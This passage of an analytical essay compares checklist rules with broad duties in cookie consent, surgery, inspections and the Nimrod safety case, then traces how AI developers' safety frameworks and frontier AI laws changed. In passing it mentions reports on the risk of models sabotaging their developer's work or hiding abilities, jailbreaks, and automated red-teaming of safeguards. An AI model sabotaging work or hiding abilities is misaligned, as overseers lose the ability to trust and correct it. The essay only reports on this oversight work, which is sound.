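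*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 40 people in which removing the opt-out button from a consent banner's first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 563 Americans installed a browser extension that showed them randomly chosen banners. The extension passed their choices on to the websites where it could, so the choices had real effects.

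Hiding "reject all" behind a settings menu cut refusals by 17.8 percentage points, from 24%, on websites participants were told to visit. In their ordinary browsing, it cut refusals by 9.4 points, from 14%. Acceptance rose by only 8 points on the assigned websites and 5 points in ordinary browsing, because some people closed the banner or picked individual settings instead. Changing the colour or order of the buttons shifted acceptance by less than four points. The larger experiment confirms that hiding the button affects people's choices, but suggests a smaller effect on consent than the 2020 study did.

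A rule requiring a visible reject button therefore addresses a real obstacle, but others remain. Just over half of the participants believed that closing a banner meant refusing cookies, while most American websites treat closing it as acceptance.

Audits show how many sites comply. The 2020 study also examined British sites that used one of five large banner suppliers. *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners* (Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed popular sites in 31 countries. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) used archived web pages to follow European sites over six years. Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2025), announced that it had tested the country's top 1,000 sites and pressed failing sites to change.

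| Audit | Sites | What a site had to do | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouwens and colleagues, 2020 | 680 in Britain | Ask for explicit consent, make refusal as easy as acceptance, leave boxes unticked | 11.8% |
| Nouwens and colleagues, 2025 | 254,148 surveyed, of which 67% had a banner | Meet minimal legal requirements | 15% of banners |
| Dimova and colleagues | 2,479 that had a banner throughout | Offer both "accept" and "reject" | 2.9% in 2018, 30.7% in 2024 |
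| ICO | 1,000 in Britain | Wait for a choice before storing advertising cookies, make refusal as easy as acceptance, respect a refusal | 41.5% unprompted, 97.9% after the ICO intervened |

The audits differ on whether regulators improved compliance. The 2025 survey found little evidence that guidance or fines had helped. Dimova and colleagues found that sites complied more often in countries whose regulator had published guidance (a correlation of 0.62) or brought more cases (0.42), but other differences between countries could explain this. Slovakia reached 43% compliance with no recorded cases or guidance. One of the researchers also works for the French regulator, whose action against Google and Meta is among the study's main examples.

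The British results are more direct evidence, because the ICO dealt with individual websites. It started by raising concerns with 134 of the top 200, according to an earlier ICO (2025) announcement. By December, 564 sites that had initially failed its checks had passed them. The ICO sent letters, opened investigations where letters did not work, and issued preliminary enforcement notices in 17 cases. A precise rule let the ICO test a thousand sites and tell each one what to fix.

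However, a site can have a reject button that does not work. In *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (2024), Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues examined about 97,000 websites popular in the European Union. Of those that offered a way to refuse, 65.4% probably collected data from people who had refused. An inspector who only looked for the button would have passed them all. The ICO also checked whether advertising cookies appeared after a refusal.

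Better banners may also be a poor use of people's time. Farronato and colleagues estimated that clear banners that treat closing as acceptance would benefit an American user by about $0.60 a week over current practice. Replacing even the best banners with a single browser setting would add another $3.70, mainly by saving time. These figures include users' time and cookie preferences, but not how one person's data might affect others. None of the banner studies measured whether people suffered less harm from the use of their data.

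### Surgical checklists

Hospitals count deaths, so surgery is a better test of whether a checklist protects people. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, the team confirms that someone has marked the surgical site and that no sponge is missing.

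In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tried the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania. The results were so striking that hospitals around the world adopted it. In 2010, Ontario began requiring hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist. This allowed Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) to test it across the province in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*.

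| | Eight hospitals | Ontario, 101 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) |

Both studies compared the same hospitals at different times, so other changes in between could have affected the results. The studies also conflict less than they seem to. Haynes and colleagues found that the death rate in the four hospitals in richer countries fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been due to chance. The improvement was clear in the four hospitals in poorer countries, where the rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. Ontario's hospitals had a low death rate to begin with, and most of their operations did not require an overnight stay.

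The Ontario study makes it very unlikely that the checklist halved deaths there, but it does not show that the checklist had no effect. The margin of error includes a reduction of up to about 20%. If the small difference in the data were real, it would amount to about 64 fewer deaths in three months.

Another possible explanation is that Ontario's surgeons did not really use the list. Almost all of the large community hospitals reported using it in 99% or 100% of operations. A coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, typically decided whether the team had completed it, and the province published each hospital's figure. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports that Lucian Leape, a patient-safety expert at Harvard, doubted those figures.

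The eight-hospital study gives some reason to share his doubts. It recorded whether teams carried out six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time. Teams did all six in 34.2% of operations before the checklist was introduced and only 56.7% afterwards, even with a full-time data collector at each hospital. Ontario's near-perfect figures counted completed checklists rather than completed steps, so a team could have a perfect record and still miss some steps.

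Training may also have mattered. Urbach and colleagues noted that the only studies to match the original results had included team training or a broader safety programme. But 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals had used some special programme to introduce the list, so training could explain the difference only if its quality varied. Timing could also have mattered, since the main comparison looked at the fourth to sixth months after each hospital started using the list, but longer and shorter periods gave similar results.

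A checklist with a narrower target had a larger effect. The physician Peter Pronovost led a programme to prevent bloodstream infections from catheters in intensive care. Staff had to wash their hands, disinfect the patient's skin, use sterile coverings and remove catheters patients no longer needed. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use, according to The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*. Each step blocks a known route for bacteria, whereas surgical patients can die for many reasons that the 19-point list doesn't address.

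### Thirty-one standards or five hundred

In *The Politics of Legalism* (1995), John and Valerie Braithwaite found that nursing home inspectors in Australia, which then had 31 broad standards, gave more consistent ratings than inspectors in the United States, which had more than 500 detailed ones. The Australian inspectors did so even though they had to judge, for example, whether a home was "homelike". This contradicts part of Kaplow's argument for precise rules, which was that people can predict how officials will apply them.

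The Braithwaites argued that nobody can properly check 500 items in one visit. American inspectors concentrated on the items they knew best or happened to notice, so even if each item was precise, a home's result depended partly on who inspected it. The Australian teams had only 31 standards, so they could consider every one, talk to residents and staff, and settle their disagreements before giving a rating.

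Inspectors can agree on a rating even when residents are poorly cared for. The number of standards was also not the only difference between the two countries, since American inspections were more legalistic and adversarial. Australia kept broadly worded standards when it changed its inspection system in the late 1990s, but in 2021 a royal commission found that substandard care was widespread. Still, the comparison suggests that adding items to make a checklist objective can make inspections less consistent.

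### The Nimrod safety case

A broad duty can also turn into paperwork even if nobody reduces it to a checklist. On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely escaped during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air pipe. This danger had been present in the aircraft's design for decades.

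The Ministry of Defence required a safety case for the aircraft. A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its writers have to find their own system's hazards and show that they have dealt with them, so in principle they cannot just work through someone else's list.

BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, prepared the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, so they treated the work as documenting a conclusion they had already reached. BAE presented the job as finished when about 40% of the hazards were still open and 30% were unclassified. The ministry's project team and its independent adviser, QinetiQ, did not catch this. The safety case also missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft, and Haddon-Cave thought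 a careful one would have prevented the loss.

He recommended shorter documents called "risk cases", written as far as possible by the people who operate and maintain the equipment. He reasoned that a long report by contractors can satisfy a requirement without anyone who works on the aircraft learning what might go wrong. He did not conclude that the ministry should replace safety cases with a fixed list.

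More recent research found a similar problem in safety audits. *Audit Masquerade* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2024) examined the corrective actions companies took after audits and found that most dealt with documents and administration rather than physical hazards. An auditor can easily find a missing signature and confirm that someone has added it. Good records can still prevent accidents, and the study did not measure whether the companies had more accidents. But it shows how an audit can produce many findings and completed actions while workers still face the same dangers, much as the FTC received favourable assessments of Facebook.

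### When a checklist helps

A checklist is most likely to help when people know what causes the harm, an item on the list acts on that cause, and users can depart from the list if it does not fit the case. The antibiotic item on the surgical checklist meets all three conditions. Bacteria in the wound cause infections, and antibiotics given within the hour before the incision help prevent them. The team can instead confirm that a patient does not need antibiotics. The eight pilot hospitals could also adjust the checklist to fit their own routines.

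Some privacy rules meet these conditions too. The payment-card industry's security standard forbids shops from keeping a card's three- or four-digit security code once the bank has authorised the payment. This narrow rule protects cardholders, because criminals use stolen codes to buy things online and cannot steal a code from a shop that has deleted it. It is also easy to check, because an auditor can search the shop's database for stored codes.

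A privacy policy acts on the cause of harm much less directly. It can prevent a harmful use of data only if customers read it, understand it and have a better alternative. A working reject button is more direct, since it can stop a website from tracking people who refuse. Neither restricts what a company does with the data of people who accept.

Letting people depart from a checklist is riskier when they benefit from doing so. A surgeon who leaves out an unnecessary antibiotic usually gains nothing, but a company that departs from a limit on using data may make money. Exceptions for companies therefore need more control, such as a written reason that someone outside the company can examine and reject.

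Checklists are least useful when nobody has yet identified the cause of harm. A list of the Nimrod's known hazards could have helped engineers manage them, but the engineers would still have had to inspect the aircraft and work out where escaping fuel could reach a hot pipe.

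## Are companies' AI safety frameworks narrowing in the same way?

AI developers wrote their first safety frameworks to prevent disasters that had not happened yet, so they had no list of known causes to work from. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to Anthropic (2026), the policy rested on "if-then" commitments to adopt stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of ability. For example, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would need stronger protection against misuse and against theft of its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

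Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly blank until it knew more about what such models could do. If a model developed abilities before the safeguards for them were ready, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, delay their release, or both.

This design combined a broad aim with some checkable parts. Anthropic aimed to keep the risk of a catastrophe acceptable, a goal that nobody can check off a list. The threshold determined when the company had to act, the safety level determined what it had to do, and the threat of a pause gave it a reason to do the work on time.

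The pause always had an exception, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The 2023 version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this to any case in which a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to act.

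### Anthropic's policy, version by version

The table draws on Anthropic's change log (2026) and on the old and new wording collected in *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers revise their frameworks. The last row is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Safety levels, with a pause if safeguards fell behind |
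| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | A promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" in place of the general pause; tests every six months instead of three; a wider exception |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | A new threshold for helping state weapons programmes; the AI research threshold split in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Sophisticated insiders no longer among the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | A complete rewrite |
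| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | A clearer AI research threshold; a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | New powers over outside reviews for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | A revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | A revised threshold for automated AI research |

Before issuing version 2.0, Anthropic reviewed its own first year and reported several lapses. It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some of the tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The first lapse could be found by checking dates, but the second mattered more because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic thought neither had created much risk, and it doubled the three-month interval between tests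 to avoid rushing them.

The thresholds for AI research caused more trouble. Under version 2.1, Anthropic had to take extra steps once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, including writing an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the affirmative case. Anthropic had by then started publishing reports on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, which partly overlapped with the affirmative case.

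In version 3.0 Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It would keep its existing ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors did. The more demanding safeguards, including security strong enough to stop a state from stealing model weights, became recommendations for the industry. Anthropic also removed its description of the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It kept a limited duty to delay. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. This duty applies only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.

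Two new documents make up for part of what the policy lost. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals and dates for meeting them. Anthropic calls these goals ambitious but achievable and does not treat them as binding. The Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall risk from Anthropic's models, including some that it uses only internally.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

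OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and version 2 in April 2025. Version 2 lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI listed this in its change log but did not mention other changes. It had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models, but version 2 leaves outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion. Under a new footnote, models made by compressing or fine-tuning a model below the "High" risk threshold will not ordinarily need additional safety measures.

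Google DeepMind has issued four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024. One threshold in version 2.0 covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development substantially, "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, from September 2025, the model must already have been used in this way. The new wording also drops the example figure of 2x and replaces the specific years with "historical rates". DeepMind's announcement described thresholds of this kind as "sharpened". Version 3.0 also allows DeepMind to consider how much risk its model would add to that from models competitors have already released.

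All three companies can therefore now consider competitors' behaviour when deciding how much protection to apply. But they have moved in different directions on numerical thresholds. DeepMind dropped its "2x", while Anthropic's version 3.0 defined its remaining AI research threshold as the ability to make two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

### What Zhu counted

Zhu compared successive versions of companies' safety frameworks, whereas other assessments score a single version. He collected every public version from the twelve developers that published a framework around and after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, along with each company's statements about its changes. Only seven of the twelve had published more than one numbered or dated version, which gave him twelve pairs of consecutive versions and 710 commitments to code.

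A commitment was any statement that the company would, intended to or might do something, or that it already did it as a standing practice. The coding had four steps:

1. Match each commitment in the older version with its counterpart in the newer one, and note any that are new.
2. Decide whether the change is material. It is if it affects the commitment's scope, its threshold, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company discloses, or what follows from a result.
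3. Record whether the company strengthened, weakened or removed the commitment, or moved it to another document. A change in both directions counts as weakening.
4. Check whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would know about the change.

Microsoft, for example, had promised in its framework to discuss possible improvements every six months. In February 2026 it weakened this to at least every twelve months. Microsoft wrote in its change log that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", so readers could tell that the timing had changed, but not that the reviews had become less frequent. Zhu called this a partial announcement. Under his strict standard, he counts it as unidentified, along with changes the company never mentioned. Under his lenient standard, he counts it as identified.

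| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Unidentified (strict) | Unidentified (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI trial version to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
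| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

Companies weakened, removed or moved 230 (75%) of the 306 existing commitments they changed. (The rows of Zhu's table add up to 307, but the percentage is the same.) In the eight revisions for which the company published an account, a reader could not identify 64% of the material changes under the strict standard and 30% under the lenient one.

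The 75% leaves out commitments that stayed the same. Counting those, companies weakened, removed or moved about 43% of all the commitments in the older versions. The 75% also leaves out the 173 commitments that companies added. If every addition counted as a strengthening, the weakenings would make up 48% of all material changes. That would be too generous, since a company can add a commitment that requires very little. The figure also weights every commitment equally, so dropping a commitment to pause counts the same as holding a meeting less often.

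Companies announced weakenings less clearly than strengthenings. Under the strict standard, they failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. The gap almost disappears under the lenient standard (33% against 30%), so it comes mainly from partial announcements, which were more common for weakenings (37%) than for strengthenings (22%). Zhu thinks this fits Meyer and Rowan's account of organisations that keep what they display separate from what they do, though he does not claim that anyone meant to hide anything. The staff who write a change log may emphasise the new parts because they are proud of them.

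By Zhu's count, Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words but did not mention 27 of 86 material changes at all. One of those changes removed a promise to keep a list of other abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its other revisions, but not for this one, its largest. Meta went further in March 2025 by replacing the file of version 1.1 without changing the version number. The new text dropped the words "match or" from its scope, so the framework covered only models that exceeded the most advanced existing ones.

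### How far to trust the numbers

An AI model from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding, and Zhu reviewed the difficult cases. No other human coded the commitments independently. Two different Claude models later coded a sample of fifty. They agreed closely with Zhu on the direction of each change, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They scored only about 0.6 on whether the company had announced the change, below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions.

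Almost all of those disagreements were over whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, which affects the strict figure. The models agreed with Zhu in 94% of cases on whether a company had left a change out entirely, which decides the lenient figure. But the lenient figure changed more as Zhu rechecked the disputed cases, falling from 53% to 30%, while the strict figure fell from 67% to 64%. Zhu also wrote the coding rules and settled the disputes, so the checks mostly show that different models apply his rules similarly. Using Anthropic's models to judge Anthropic's policy risks bias, but there is little sign that they favoured the company, since they and Zhu coded 93% of the changes to existing commitments in version 3.0 as weakening.

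The study also has no comparison group. Companies may announce even fewer of their changes to privacy policies or environmental pledges, but nobody has measured this in the same way. The direction of the changes is the firmer result, because the coders agreed on it and it doesn't depend on any one company. When Zhu left out each developer in turn, the share of weakenings stayed between 67% and 78%.

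### A second document for the law

In December 2025, two months before version 3.0, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's new law on frontier AI and other legal requirements. The Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and, Anthropic said, would describe the company's view of best practice, even where that view went beyond the law or differed from it.

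Much of the compliance framework grew out of practices that Anthropic already followed. Edelman found something similar among employers, whose own procedures became the accepted evidence that they had obeyed the law. Anthropic had hoped for such an influence from the start, and it counts the new laws among its policy's successes. It welcomed California's law partly because, in its words, "these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". These commitments were transparency practices, such as publishing a framework. They did not include the pause, which Anthropic dropped from its voluntary policy soon afterwards.

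Moving a commitment to the compliance document could also make it less specific. Version 2.2 of the voluntary policy called for plans to audit Anthropic's security, checks on whether a sample of controls worked, and regular independent testing by experts with a strong record in the field. Version 3.0 left these out. The closest text Zhu found is in the compliance framework, which states that security controls "are regularly tested and independently reviewed". An ordinary annual review could satisfy that sentence. Anthropic's actual tests may be as thorough as before, but a reader can no longer tell what they should include.

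The compliance document is also broader in that, when Anthropic introduced it, it covered cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological threats, which Anthropic removed from the voluntary policy in version 3.0. The compliance document is therefore not simply a shorter version of the voluntary policy. Its early history is hard to check. Anthropic lists what it changed in each version, but it had taken down the previous three, so Zhu could find only the latest, from July 2026.

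Microsoft's framework used to call for a review every six months. The European Union's code of practice sets a minimum of one every twelve months, and Microsoft moved to the longer interval when it aligned its framework with its legal duties. This suggests that the law can also affect voluntary promises by replacing a stricter voluntary rule with the legal minimum.

### Narrowing or its opposite?

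DeepMind removed the "2x" but kept its broad concern about AI speeding up AI research. This is not how the FTC narrowed privacy. The FTC kept the principles its staff could score and dropped a limit on collection that they could not. xAI made a change similar to DeepMind's in June 2026. Under its earlier framework, a model was acceptable for release only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The new framework refers instead to whether risks are "acceptable".

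These changes look more like the vague privacy policies that gave the FTC little to enforce. When a developer removes a number from a threshold, it becomes harder for anyone to show that the developer crossed it and failed to act. In both cases the company writes the standard that outsiders will use to judge it. Anthropic's removal of its pause requirement is a clearer case of weakening, because it changed what the company had to do as well as how easily others could check.

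Version 3.0 has narrowed elsewhere, in the Roadmap. The broad aim of keeping catastrophic risk low is now mostly a recommendation to the industry, and Anthropic's own duties include a list of goals chosen partly because the company can achieve them. By 2 April 2026 it had marked two as complete, which were to launch ambitious research projects on security and to write an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Both goals are procedural, since neither required anything to become safer, though Anthropic replaced the first with more detailed goals for the projects.

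Other goals require a result. Anthropic aimed to build an internal method for breaking through its own safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. By January 2027, the method had to find at least as much as all the outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that pays people for finding weaknesses in the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), an automated system met the goal in October 2026. This goal can be checked, and meeting it could make models safer if engineers fix what the system finds. But Anthropic chose the comparison and judged the outcome.

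The Risk Reports are much closer to safety cases, like the one for the Nimrod aircraft, than to checklists. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August presents an argument about misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. It makes eight claims, such as that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, and lists ways the argument could be wrong. The report carries a similar danger to the Nimrod safety case, because its writers work for the company that wants to keep using the models.

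### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic. He defended the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published the same day. He considers the loss of the implied pause the biggest change and wishes the original policy had not given such a strong impression of promising one. He wanted the policies to push companies to work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that laws could later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks, and he argues that a pause was not their purpose.

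Karnofsky mainly argues that rigid commitments distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. Under the old policy, the company could have been forced to stop for years if it found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, because nobody knew how to protect model weights against the most capable states. Staff therefore felt great pressure to conclude that the models fell short of the threshold or that the safeguards were on track. Karnofsky does not think they made any unreasonable decisions, but he did not want the assessments to depend on staff resisting that pressure.

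He also thinks that people obey only the letter of a rule when its demands seem unreasonable. He gives ASL-3 security as an example of a mixed result. It concentrated effort on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how much data could leave the company's systems. He considers that a reasonable bet but worries that Anthropic neglected duller improvements that would have protected it against many kinds of attack. If he is right, the specific standard narrowed the company's security work, much as breach notification drew attention towards one kind of privacy harm.

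Evidence about danger also turned out less clear than the if-then design assumed. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the biological risk was low. Nine months later, after a good deal of research, it still could not show that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects companies to spend a long time unable to show either. He believes a company that paused during that time would look alarmist and fall behind without persuading anyone else to slow down.

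Some of Karnofsky's own evidence supports firm commitments, however. He believes that Anthropic's protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, became stronger than it would have been without the policy. Many teams had to cooperate, and a definite requirement helped get them to do it. One of the privacy officers Waldman interviewed wanted clearer rules for much the same reason. Karnofsky credits a public goal backed by the leadership, not the threat of a pause. Anthropic had both at the time, so it is impossible to tell from its experience which one was responsible. The Roadmap relies on that kind of goal without the threat of a pause.

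### The critics' reply and GovAI's assessment

Critics reply that a flexible policy only changes how commercial pressure distorts a company's judgment. A company that once had a motive to deny crossing a threshold now has a motive to describe a risk as acceptable, or as small compared with what its competitors are doing. Karnofsky accepts that vague policies leave more room for such reasoning. He says nothing in the new text forces a company to write a good Risk Report, so the system depends on staff who take it seriously and on outsiders who compare different companies' reports.

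Williams and Freund speak for themselves, not for GovAI. They began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. They agree that one company cannot solve the problem alone. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they prefer an honest account of what the company will do to a promise that it would break or escape through the exception. They also stress that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place.

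They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted wide attention, and admitting high risk in a report that justifies a release will attract less. They think Anthropic has lost some people's trust by letting them believe the pause was binding. They also point out that it could have bound itself in less burdensome ways, such as a minimum budget for its Roadmap goals or board approval for releasing the most capable models. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to black out, which they call "grading its own homework". Independent review of a Risk Report is compulsory only in narrow circumstances.

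Some evidence supports their concern that other companies would copy the weaker promises but not the new reports. In April 2026 Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" as its response to a high-risk model, and openly listed the change. The new rule still requires Meta to reduce the risk to a moderate level before release. Ten days later DeepMind revised its framework, strengthening more commitments than it weakened. The two companies were not necessarily reacting to Anthropic.

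### Meeting the threshold in November 2026

Anthropic soon decided that it had met its remaining threshold for AI research, which concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI improves. The decision appears in a document that the company filed on 10 November as part of its plan to sell shares to the public, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had said in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

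Anthropic had kept a number in its threshold and still had to rely on judgement, so DeepMind's "2x" might not have removed much of the need for it either. The decision also gives some support to Karnofsky's prediction that companies would find it easier to be frank once an unwelcome finding no longer triggered a pause, since Anthropic declared a threshold met before it had direct evidence. But one case cannot show that Anthropic would have decided differently under the old policy.

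Anthropic has since held back anyway. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It had also delayed training a new model by more than a month to improve its defences against theft, according to *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (EconoTimes, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive still rejects halting AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but argues companies need to slow down and that the law should help set the pace.

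A company can evidently pause without having promised to. But the 2023 commitment covered scaling models as well as releasing them, and it tied the pause to particular safeguards, so an outsider could have asked which safeguard was missing and whether Anthropic had since put it in place. Under version 3.1 and later, Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit, but outside the limited case in which it has a clear lead, it has not committed to any condition that would require a pause.

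## Do frontier AI laws require safety or published procedures?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Such frameworks were previously voluntary. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) was the first of these laws, and the other two copy most of it. None of the three sets a level of safety that a model must reach before release, so the developer sets that level in its framework, if it sets one at all.

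The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. A Code of Practice explains how they can do so. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the code. Meta declined, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

The table compares the four regimes by the harms they cover, whether they govern results or steps, who writes the standard and what counts as proof. The column for the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* describes the amended version, which the governor signed in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). SB 315 is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

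| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 training operations | Same | Same | Over 10^25, with exceptions in both directions |
| Harms covered | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised cyberattacks or crimes, or loss of control | Same | Same | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation |
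| Results or steps | Steps | Steps | Steps | Mostly steps, with some required results |
| Who writes the standard | The developer, on ten set topics | The developer, on the same topics but "in detail" | The developer, on the same topics | The developer, within the code's requirements |
| What counts as proof | Published framework and model reports; confidential reports to the state | Same | Same, plus a yearly outside audit | Reports to the EU's AI Office, often with outside evaluation |
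| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In the three states, most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A single $1 million fine would therefore be less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue, although the company could face several fines at once.

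The states' definition of catastrophic risk excludes discrimination, ordinary fraud and a weapon that would kill forty people. A court can apply the casualty threshold after a disaster, but nobody can tell before a model's release whether it would help kill forty people or sixty.

The European code comes closest to requiring a result. A developer that signs it may release a model only after determining that the systemic risks are acceptable, and must justify that decision in a report to the AI Office. The developer's security must also be good enough to keep out criminals and disloyal employees, though not necessarily hostile states. The developer still proposes what "acceptable" means, but the AI Office reads its argument and can challenge it.

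### The bans that California and New York dropped

In 2024, California's legislature had passed SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a stricter version of SB 53. Before training a model, a developer had to be able to shut it down completely. The developer also had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similar harms, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing them. The bill also required developers to hire an outside auditor every year.

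Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53. His main published objection applied to that bill too, because it still covered only models trained with very large amounts of computing. But it left out SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases, its shutdown requirement and its audits. Newsom may have thought that a disclosure duty covering the wrong models would do less damage than a ban covering them.

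New York enacted a safety requirement but repealed it before it took effect. The RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of serious harm, according to Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026). The governor had already negotiated an amendment that repealed the whole article and, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains, replaced much of it with text similar to California's.

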